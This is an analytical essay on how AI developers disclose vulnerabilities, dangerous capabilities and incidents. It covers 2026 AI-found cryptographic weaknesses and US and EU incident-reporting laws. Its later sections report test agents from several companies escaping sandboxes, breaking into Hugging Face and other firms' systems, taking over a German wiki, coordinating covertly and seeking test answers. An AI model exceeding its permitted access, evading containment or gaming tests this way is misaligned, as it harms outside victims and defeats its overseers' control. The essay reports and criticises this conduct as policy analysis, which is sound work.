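Governments sometimes find flaws and keep them for spying. Under the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), American agencies tell the vendor by default, unless the government has a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. According to *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*, the process covers newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known, and the agency that finds one sends a description to a secretariat. A board drawn from several departments then weighs the danger to the public against the flaw's value for intelligence, and every year it reviews each flaw it has kept.

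Inside Privacy notes that the NSA, which perhaps has the most to gain from keeping flaws secret, runs the secretariat. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals with an exploit that the NSA had developed and then lost. The White House published the rules that November, after criticism that attackers had used flaws the government had withheld.

Keeping a flaw secret is easiest to defend when nobody else is likely to find it, as RAND's 5.7% rediscovery rate suggested. If several AI models can find the same flaw within weeks, a government that keeps it secret gets less use out of it and leaves its citizens exposed to more potential attackers. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the process has to change because AI will find so many flaws.

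A developer that finds a flaw in a vendor's software should therefore tell the vendor at the same time as it tells the NSA. Otherwise it may let the agency decide whether the vendor finds out, which the vendor's customers would never have agreed to.

### When nobody can issue a fix

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. The AI model Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a way to halve the scheme's effective key strength in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. Experts had been examining HAWK for two years. Its designers withdrew it the day after the paper came out, according to the website PostQuantum.com. Publication was easy to justify because nobody had deployed HAWK and its designers could stop anyone from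 adopting it.

Flaws in systems already in use can take much longer to repair. Project Zero allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, which were flaws in the design of computer processors, though it had extended only 10 of 2,103 deadlines by July 2025. Anthropic also makes exceptions for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a new technical specification. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are also slow to repair.

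A dangerous capability may have no fix. If a model can design a pathogen, its developer can block the requests or keep the model private, but this doesn't stop another company's model from learning to do the same. Those who could reduce the harm include vaccine makers, health agencies and DNA-synthesis companies, but none of them is the vendor or can declare the problem solved. A disclosure period that begins when the finder tells the vendor will therefore never start, and a developer could follow the rule and stay silent for years.

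A 90-day deadline works for software flaws because publication puts pressure on a company that can act, and because most companies do act before the deadline. Copying it for AI findings wouldn't solve the problem, since publishing a pathogen design after 90 days would give attackers the design without putting pressure on anyone in particular. A better rule would start the clock when the developer reaches its conclusion and apply only to the existence of the finding. When the time runs out, the developer would have to confirm that it has a finding or give an outside body a new reason for waiting. It could keep the details secret for as long as they remained dangerous.

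### Telling defenders first

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) proposes creating a clearing house, called the coordinator, for reports of dual-use capabilities, meaning those useful for both good and harmful purposes. AI developers and other finders would send it evidence of such capabilities. It would pass the important reports to defenders, mainly government agencies responsible for the threatened area, who could investigate and prepare before the capability spread. Some reports would be voluntary and others might be compulsory.

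Like any private warning, this would work less well if thousands of hospitals had to act on it. Anthropic ran into this problem with Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 large organisations early access to Mythos Preview. In May 2026 it let them share their findings more widely, after lawmakers and others complained that smaller organisations were at a disadvantage. Representative Josh Gottheimer told the company that nobody should be "contractually restricted from warning others" (Quartz, 2026).

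Developers can also warn one another. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposed that they disclose significant risks and remedies to each other, modelled on how software flaws are disclosed. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities. Such sharing helps when the remedy is a better safeguard each company can install. But the warnings don't reach the vaccine makers, and rivals have an obvious reason to be wary of telling each other what their unreleased models can do.

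The government's part of the plan suffered a setback and has since partly recovered. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote, an order by President Biden required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The White House launched a clearing house called Gold Eagle in July 2026 under an order Trump had issued in June. It collects reports of software flaws from government and industry and helps decide which to fix first, but SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that it mainly coordinates and doesn't direct companies to fix anything. At the launch, officials hadn't specified who would run it day to day or how they would protect its data, which is a serious omission because the data includes unrepaired flaws.

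*CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes a tool, introduced in August, designed to identify duplicate reports. The tool should save maintainers some work and might at last produce a figure for how often flaws are rediscovered. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first.

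Gold Eagle resembles the coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues wanted, but it handles software flaws, which people could already report to vendors and CERT/CC. A company that discovers its model can design a pathogen must still work out for itself which officials, laboratories and manufacturers to call.

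## What happened when AI models found weaknesses in internet cryptography?

In 2026, unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in internet cryptography. The companies knew to tell the US government, and did so. Telling everyone else was harder, because no vendor can patch a flaw in mathematics and most banks, phones and websites rely on the same few algorithms. Between 25 November and 5 December, the public heard rumours, then what sounded like an all-clear, then two official warnings that seemed to disagree, and finally a confirmation from the companies.

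### The rumours

On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, tried to convey how quickly AI was overturning his field. AI had recently proved the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, a long-standing conjecture about the limits of computation, so readers were ready to believe almost anything about the leading labs. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026), Aaronson also thought the labs were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells" and predicted that some of the new algorithms would break cryptosystems already in use. Mowshowitz thinks much of the early alarm came from people misinterpreting this.

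In October, OpenAI released a list of 376 mathematical papers, none of them on cryptography, and some people began to wonder where the cryptography was. Birch (2026) repeated the question in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, looked for evidence, and found that AI had made some progress against cryptography, "but not yet where it matters most". When a company publishes hundreds of papers across mathematics, readers notice a missing subject, much as they notice when a developer stops reporting a score it has always reported.

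On 27 November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that he had specific information that the labs would soon publish a major theoretical result, which would not endanger any cryptosystem in use. He had also heard "endless rumors" of more dangerous breaks, but knew nothing specific about them. The next day, Cook (2026) gave a reason in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* to suspect that the labs were not holding back any such breakthrough.

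An Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, then added to the speculation by posting a link to the website of a new group of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The best available source for this is a weak one, Barlark's AI-written satire *Scott Aaronson Is Virtually Certain. The Evidence Is Not Available* (2026). In its account, people took the link for an announcement, and Weis later explained that it wasn't one and that the group had no official tie to Anthropic. The site promised a statement but had not yet published it. On the morning of 30 November, the page for the statement named no algorithm, no affected service and nothing for a user to do, according to GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026). An empty page like this draws attention to a danger without helping anyone deal with it.

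The title of the coming paper leaked the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, explains that Charles Hoskinson, one of many people who had received a briefing, posted a hash of the title so that he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono then had two AI models guess plausible titles until one matched. (A long random number added to the title before hashing would have prevented this.)

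### What Anthropic published on 30 November

When you visit your bank's website, your browser checks a digital signature to make sure the site belongs to the bank. The browser and the bank also agree on a secret key, even though a stranger may be listening, and use it to scramble what they send each other. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) uses the term "symmetric ciphers" for the codes that do this scrambling. Public-key methods, such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, handle the signatures and the key agreement.

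An attacker who breaks the key agreement can read the messages, including any he recorded years ago. If he breaks the signatures, he can impersonate the bank, send out a fake software update or spend someone else's bitcoin.

In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could break RSA. Nobody has yet built one powerful enough to do so, and *Cryptopocalypse* (Recht, 2026) notes that engineers have never used a quantum computer to factor a number larger than 15. NIST, the US standards agency, has still chosen replacements meant to resist quantum computers. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes these replacements as a family of algorithms.

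Several of the replacements rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking these replacements means solving problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. NIST's versions use grids with a repeating algebraic structure, which allows smaller keys but also gives attackers a pattern to exploit. Aaronson had long thought the smaller keys were not worth that risk.

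Anthropic's unreleased models found a way for a quantum computer to exploit the pattern. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that, for a fixed number of repeating parts, the time the attack takes grows roughly like:

n^(c log n)

Here n is the size of each part and c is a constant. This grows much more slowly than an exponential, but a large c can still make the attack too slow to use in practice. As an invented example, suppose an older attack takes 2^n steps and the new one takes n^(20 log₂ n). When n is 65,536, the new attack is faster, taking 2^5,120 steps rather than 2^65,536. But when n is 256, it is slower, taking 2^1,280 steps rather than 2^256.

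NIST's standards keep n at 256 and add more parts for greater security. CIRG estimated that the real attack would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations, even against the smallest versions of the standards. For comparison, the observable universe contains very roughly 2^266 atoms. Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers, and some of its other results strengthened the case for lattices without the repeating structure.

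Anthropic had shared the results with several of CIRG's members on 16 November. Aaronson could not see why Anthropic hadn't published them once the rumours started, since the results posed no imminent threat. Waiting did let CIRG publish its assessment the same day as the results, but that hardly justified a few days of wild speculation.

The publication also reassured people more than it should have. Anthropic said its results "do not have practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). That was true of the lattice results. According to *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann 2026), the announcement seemed to end speculation about a more imminent threat. On 1 December, Recht condemned "irresponsible rumor mongering" about AI companies cracking encryption.

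But Anthropic almost certainly knew by then of a separate weakness in cryptography already in use, because the government announced such discoveries the next day. The public had been asking whether the labs had broken something in use, and many people concluded from Anthropic's truthful answer about a different result that they hadn't. Anthropic could have added that the paper did not settle the other rumours and that the company would not discuss unpublished work. Some readers would have taken this as confirmation, but fewer would have dismissed the danger.

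### Two warnings on one day

On 2 December the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use, and that these, alongside the existing worry about quantum computers, presented "a significant threat". The same day the NSA issued a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Here the three agencies wrote that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". (Both documents call AI "SI", for Super Intelligence, which can't have helped.)

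The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not reconcile the two statements. Strictly, both can be true, because a threat may be significant but years away, or immediate for only a few targets. But few readers parse official warnings that closely, and news outlets emphasized different parts. The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026) led with the danger, while Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, opened by reporting that officials saw no immediate threat. Tangermann's headline wrongly reported that the NSA had announced that AI labs had "broken major encryption protocols".

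The agencies also did not make clear whether they meant Anthropic's lattice paper. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, noted that the NSA named no companies or algorithms and did not say whether the discoveries went beyond those already public. Matishak and Martin saw clues that the discoveries did go further in the NSA's use of the plural "companies" and its unchanged advice to use the lattice standards.

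This ambiguity could have done damage, because anyone who thought the warning was about lattices might have postponed switching to them, which was the opposite of what the NSA wanted. CIRG had already warned that delay would mean relying longer on older systems, which a much smaller quantum computer could break.

### What the companies said before 5 December

Anthropic and OpenAI had not commented on the rumours by 1 December, according to Barlark. After the NSA's warning, they joined Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in a public statement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*). The eight companies said they "strongly support" the government's guidance and were working to help organisations follow it, according to Tangermann.

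All eight companies signed the same text, so nobody could tell from a signature which of them had found something. The Navy protected its ships in much the same way. But the NSA had just announced that the discoveries existed, so the companies could hide only who had made them, and few of the eight were likely to have done so. Endorsing the government's advice also differs from refusing to confirm or deny a finding, because people who get a refusal at least know that the company hasn't answered their question.

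The arrangement soon broke down. Cloudflare's chief executive hinted in public that the matter was a big deal and that there were worse things than cracking RSA-2048, a widely used form of RSA. On 3 December the *Financial Times* tied the warning to OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed to the newspaper that there had been a new and valid discovery. His agency, which the NSA had briefed, said the discovery concerned non-lattice algorithms in use, a point the American agencies had left open.

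### The joint statement

On Saturday 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government had been referring to their findings.

| Confirmed | Denied | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Each company separately found weaknesses in some internet cryptography | An immediate threat to the public | Which algorithms are weak |
| The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed | Any effect on NIST's post-quantum standards | How the companies found the weaknesses |
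| Both companies reported them to the US government | Any connection with Anthropic's lattice papers | Exactly when they found them |

By then, the companies revealed little by confirming that the findings existed, but they revealed more by saying that they had made them separately. Defenders can infer that a third team could do the same, and the companies pointed out that American labs "are not the only research labs". The disclosure may also encourage such a team to try.

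The companies were asking everyone to adopt the post-quantum standards five days after Anthropic had published an attack on the mathematics behind several of them, so they needed to clear those standards. But they could not safely have kept clearing algorithms one at a time, because clearing four out of five suspected algorithms would have identified the fifth.

The reason for withholding the algorithms and the methods is that answering narrow questions is dangerous. An attacker who knows which algorithm is weak can use his own models to look for the weakness, and organisations will need years to replace some of the equipment that uses the algorithm.

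The companies did not explain why they withheld the exact dates. An attacker might learn from the dates how quickly a capable model can find such a weakness. The public would also learn how long the companies and the government waited before warning anyone, and whether Anthropic knew of its finding when it sold shares to the public in November. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", which outsiders can't check. The pause in Anthropic's cryptography research since October suggests officials were already worried by then. Naming the month of each report would have let people judge the delay while telling attackers very little.

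### What the advice to migrate gave away

Outsiders could infer roughly where the weaknesses were, although the companies had not said. The post-quantum standards replace the older public-key methods but not the symmetric ciphers, so the weaknesses are presumably in the public-key methods. The companies nearly confirmed this when they explained that the new standards use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

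The NSA's detailed guidance seemed to narrow the search further. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA told operators to remove several methods, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. It suggested larger versions of older algorithms, such as RSA with a 3,072-bit key, as a possible stopgap for systems that could not yet switch. An attacker might conclude that cryptocurrency signatures were a better target than large RSA keys.

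That inference is shaky because the NSA might have given the same advice without any discovery. It did not say that any of these algorithms had become weaker, and it told operators to remove only algorithms that it doesn't approve for national security systems anyway. The guidance therefore protected the secret better than it first appears.

Bitcoin owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, and nobody had said whether elliptic curves were safe. The Rupture Brief reports that bitcoin closed near $59,600 on Tuesday 1 December and stood near $43,200 by mid-afternoon on Saturday, a fall of more than 25%. The companies' statement lifted the price from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 within three minutes, but the gain soon disappeared.

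The cause of a price change is hard to prove, but these movements fit with investors wanting information about elliptic curves and not getting it. A bank can respond to a vague warning by starting to replace its own systems, but someone who owns bitcoin can't change the network's signature scheme alone, so the most obvious protection was to sell.

### Did defenders move faster?

Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

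The effect on everyone else is harder to separate from migration efforts that were already under way. In March, Google had brought its recommended deadline forward to 2029. On 22 June, President Trump signed an order to speed up the government's migration, and two days later *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) explained how agencies should do it. The order gave agencies until 2030 to protect key agreement in their most important systems, until 2031 to protect signatures there, and until 2035 to finish. Operators of national security systems already faced a deadline of 1 January 2027. The December warnings gave all of them a stronger reason to hurry, but it is too early to know how many did.

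An early warning was useful even if nobody could yet exploit the weaknesses. The NSA wrote that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, so every month of delay exposes more of it. Some devices also check their software with a signature method that nobody can change after purchase, so an organisation that buys the wrong equipment this winter may have to throw it away.

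### Should they have said less, or more?

Officials could have pushed for a faster migration without mentioning any discovery, because the threat from quantum computers was already a reason to migrate. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an Axios report that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work. Every foreign intelligence service could learn from the announcements that there was something worth stealing. Silence might also have spared bitcoin owners some of their losses, at least for a while.

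But organisations had heard about quantum computers for years and had made plans for the 2030s, so an agency that suddenly told them to hurry would have had to explain what had changed. With rumours already in the newspapers, reporters would have asked whether AI companies had found something. Officials would have had to confirm it, lie, or refuse to answer, which nearly everyone would have taken as a yes.

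The Rupture Brief makes the opposite complaint, that without a named algorithm each operator must judge alone whether the companies' 2027 deadline applies to it. A hospital that can't replace everything by then would like to know whether to start with the connections that carry medical records or the signatures that protect its equipment. Naming the algorithm would help it choose, but would also help attackers immediately, and the hospital might need years to finish the replacements. The companies could more safely have explained how they chose the deadline. If they expect others to find the weaknesses by mid-2027, the hospital needs to know that more than it needs the algorithm's name.

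The strongest criticism is that key facts came three days late. On 5 December the companies said who had made the discoveries, that these had nothing to do with the lattice papers, and that the post-quantum standards were unaffected. Releasing this information on 2 December would have given an attacker almost no advantage and spared defenders most of the confusion. The government and the two companies should have released it together, in one document.

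They had been consulting closely on "what to disclose and when", yet Axios reported that the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected. Agreeing on a text takes time, and a draft that many people see can leak, as the lattice paper's title did. A company could avoid much of this by agreeing on a short public statement with officials when it first reports a finding. The statement would then be ready if a rumour spread or an agency acted early.

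### What the cryptographers propose

CIRG offers to advise researchers on disclosing a break, communicating with those affected and planning for resilience. In its assessment of the lattice results, it urged organisations adopting NIST's standards to choose the highest security level each application can support. It encouraged them to combine schemes based on different mathematics, so that one discovery would not break both, and to design systems that let them replace an algorithm quickly. It also asked NIST and other standards bodies to approve a wider range of designs, even if they are somewhat less efficient.

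These measures would give companies much less reason to keep future findings secret for long. If operators could replace any algorithm within weeks, a company that found a weakness could disclose it almost as quickly as software researchers disclose flaws.

CIRG also asked AI labs to report failed attacks as well as successful ones, and to say how hard they had tried to break each system. With that information, a failed attack would be useful evidence that a system is strong. But while the December weaknesses remain secret, a complete list of the systems that resisted attack would reveal the vulnerable ones by omission. The labs could start by publishing their failed attacks on the post-quantum standards, which they have already said are unaffected, and share their other failed attacks with cryptographers in confidence.

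## What must a developer say about incidents and security breaches?

There are no public reports of anyone using the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping secret, so the companies had no known victims to inform. Silence about an incident is harder to justify, because it has usually harmed someone already. The incident may be an AI model breaking into another company's computers, or a thief breaking into the developer's. Models from several companies broke into other companies' systems in 2026, and American law required very little reporting of these break-ins.

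### The laws on reporting

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, set the pattern for other states. It covers companies that train frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Companies that train frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
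| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Companies that train frontier models | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after deciding that one has occurred |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| US securities rule | Companies with publicly traded shares | Material cybersecurity incidents | The public, in a filing | Four business days after deciding that one is material |

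SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in injury or death. The second is loss of control of a model with the same result. The third is a catastrophic risk coming true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

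The report can be very short. It needs the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal website, these reports are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also publish an annual summary that names nobody. A company can therefore do everything SB 53 requires after an incident while the public learns only that some developer had one.

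New York's law requires the same four items, according to IRMI. Its deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. Under the governor's memo in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), this period starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, so a developer that takes a month to decide can still report on time.

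The European rules require more. The AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused. A signatory has two days to send a first report if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code counts theft of a model's weights as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt. The company must describe the chain of events and the people affected, then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the problem. The AI Office has to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in these reports, so the public may never see them.

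Only the securities rule is designed to inform the public. The rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, requires a listed company to describe the nature, scope, timing and likely effect of a material cybersecurity incident. The company may leave out technical details that would hamper its response. It may also delay the filing if the US Attorney General decides that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by another 30, then by 60 more in extraordinary national security cases. To delay beyond these 120 days, the company needs special permission from the Commission.

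Anthropic came under this rule when it went public in 2026, but OpenAI has not yet listed its shares. The rule also mainly covers damage to a company's own systems. If Anthropic's model broke into a hospital's systems but did no harm at Anthropic, the rule would not clearly require a filing, even though the breach might matter more to the hospital than to Anthropic's shareholders.

Congress has not replaced the state laws. In its account of the 2026 incidents, Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, noted that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law. At the end of September, AI executives met President Trump and endorsed industry self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). California can let developers follow federal reporting rules that are at least substantially equivalent to its own, and Davis Polk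 describes a similar power in New York.

### Redactions and refusals

SB 53 also limits what a developer can hide when there has been no incident. When a large developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It can redact the document to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. If it does, it must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" and keep the unredacted text for five years.

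The duty to describe a redaction applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". Suppose a developer deletes a sentence saying that its model has found a way around a particular vaccine. A label reading "vaccine result, removed for public safety" would reveal much of the finding. The developer could choose a vaguer label, and in an extreme case it might argue that it cannot safely mark the gap at all. Readers would then not know that anything was missing, which is worse for them than an open refusal.

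The exception is necessary but easy to abuse. Because the company must keep the unredacted original, the state's attorney general may later be able to find out whether a redacted sentence was dangerous or just embarrassing. Embarrassment is not a permitted reason for redaction. The law arguably also requires more than Anthropic provided in its sabotage report on Opus 4.6, which gave two general reasons for its redactions without showing which applied where.

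A large developer does not have to publish anything about a model that it uses only internally, but it must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. So it may refuse to tell a reporter whether an unreleased model is dangerous, but it can't refuse to tell the state. The requirement is weak because it covers "any" assessment, so a company that has made none has nothing to summarise.

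The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer therefore breaks the law if it knowingly denies a dangerous finding about such a risk, but generally not if it declines to discuss an unreleased model.

### An attack that fell below the threshold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a lawsuit California later filed. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' hacking ability, and the agents seem to have been looking for answers to the test.

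At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had already explained why. California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident the same way, and the attack had caused no injury or enormous financial loss, so it could qualify only if it involved deception. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every available means to finish their task. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke an escape, so the exemption for deliberate tests might not apply. But someone would still have to show that the attack demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

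Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often need a detailed investigation to answer such questions, and a report is supposed to prompt that investigation. The law should therefore not make reporting depend on the answers. They would require companies to report stolen models and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. Companies would send a brief notice first and the details after dealing with the emergency.

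The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. That is sensible because officials who receive thousands of trivial reports will miss the important one. But an attack on another company by hundreds of agents isn't trivial, and the law requires only a few sentences about it.

OpenAI has since asked for a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended wider incident reporting and state power to order an emergency shutdown. These are still proposals.

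The European code might have applied to the attack, since it gives signatories five days to report serious cyberattacks involving their models. It is less clear how far the code covers an unreleased model in an internal test. If OpenAI did report the attack to the AI Office, it could have done so without telling the public.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

OpenAI kept an earlier breach from the public for more than a year. In early 2023 a hacker got into its internal messaging systems and stole details about its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information, and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned about the breach in July 2024 from a *New York Times*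 article by Cade Metz.

The first reason explains why OpenAI had nobody obvious to notify. The second is weaker, because the FBI might have been able to check it and OpenAI didn't ask. OpenAI could have reported the breach to the FBI without making it public. It may also have had a good reason to keep quiet while it was securing its systems, but it is hard to see what it was still protecting by staying silent a year later.

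OpenAI moved much faster when a breach exposed customers' data. In November 2025 an attacker stole the names and email addresses of some OpenAI users from Mixpanel, an analytics company. OpenAI received the affected data from Mixpanel on 25 November and told the public the next day. Law and long-standing custom require companies to disclose stolen personal information, but they did little to make OpenAI disclose stolen research.

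According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the July 2026 attack on its own, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests. Hugging Face told the public on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI identified its models as the attackers on 21 July. Scientific American quotes OpenAI as saying that it discovered this "after investigating", but the quote doesn't show when OpenAI first suspected its models. Five days is fast compared with ordinary breaches, but during that time the public and Hugging Face's customers did not know who was responsible.

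More worrying details followed. In early August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the agents had worked together through message boards (Fortune, 2026). In a report on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. Mission Local found that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, though outside investigators had agreed not to examine how well the company responded.

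OpenAI also said that the July incident had not affected customer data, while Hugging Face said that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports both statements. They can both be true if OpenAI meant only its own customers, but someone whose dataset was on Hugging Face would still have good reason to find OpenAI's statement misleading. OpenAI could have avoided this by adding a few words to specify whose customers it meant.

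### The German website

OpenAI handled a related incident much worse. In the spring of 2026, its agents took over a 25-year-old German programming wiki that they had permission only to read. Euronews (2026) reported that they posted more than 18,000 messages there. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, spotted the activity in August.

The public learned about the incident on 4 September from Reuters, where Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks but kept it quiet. OpenAI first said that it could not "meaningfully respond" to a report it had not been able to review, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website, used it to collaborate on benchmarks* (2026). The next day, according to Satter, OpenAI confirmed that its agents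 had used wiki sites as message boards and said that such incidents needed more transparency.

OpenAI's first response neither denied the incident nor openly refused to discuss it. The response may have been accurate about the researchers' report, which was still unpublished. But if officials already knew about the incident, they could have said whether it had happened without reading the report. Most people would have taken the response to mean that OpenAI had only just heard about the incident. OpenAI could have refused honestly by saying "We do not discuss incidents that we are still investigating," provided it really followed that policy.

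Nolan (2026) noted in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the incident closely paralleled the events leading to the Hugging Face attack. It is unclear whether OpenAI learned about the wiki early enough to have prevented that attack, but telling the public would still have helped find other affected sites. Fortune (2026) reported that by 9 September, five days after the Reuters article, researchers had identified several more sites where agents had taken unauthorised actions. The owner of a small website may have no security staff and no reason to look for AI agents until someone explains what to look for.

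### Anthropic, Meta and Google

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Representative Casar then asked whether there were others. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It judged their behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

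Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their models. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. In all these cases, the models were supposed to be taking a test.

The timing suggests that one company's disclosure can lead others to check their records, or at least to publish what they have already found. The date of an announcement is a poor measure of candour, even if Anthropic's first announcement looks prompt compared with OpenAI's silence about the German website. A company that searches its logs thoroughly may find more incidents, and find them later, than one that barely looks. It is more useful to measure how long a company waited to announce an incident after learning of it, and whether it told the victim in the meantime. An incident report should therefore give the date the company learned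 of the incident and the date it told the victim.

### The lawsuit and the inquiry

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua, he alleges in the complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public.

This does not prove that OpenAI misled anyone. Some of the other incidents may have been trivial, and a company has no general duty to publish every malfunction. If OpenAI presented the 27 as examples, readers could guess that there were more. But if it let readers think that the list was complete, it told a half-truth of the kind that securities law forbids even where it allows "no comment". OpenAI could have avoided this doubt by publishing the total number of incidents and explaining why it was withholding details of the others.

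Bonta is relying on California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits fraudulent business practices, so a company can break it by misleading people about an incident that it never had to report. Penalties are up to $2,500 per violation, which is very little for OpenAI unless the court counts many violations. But Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

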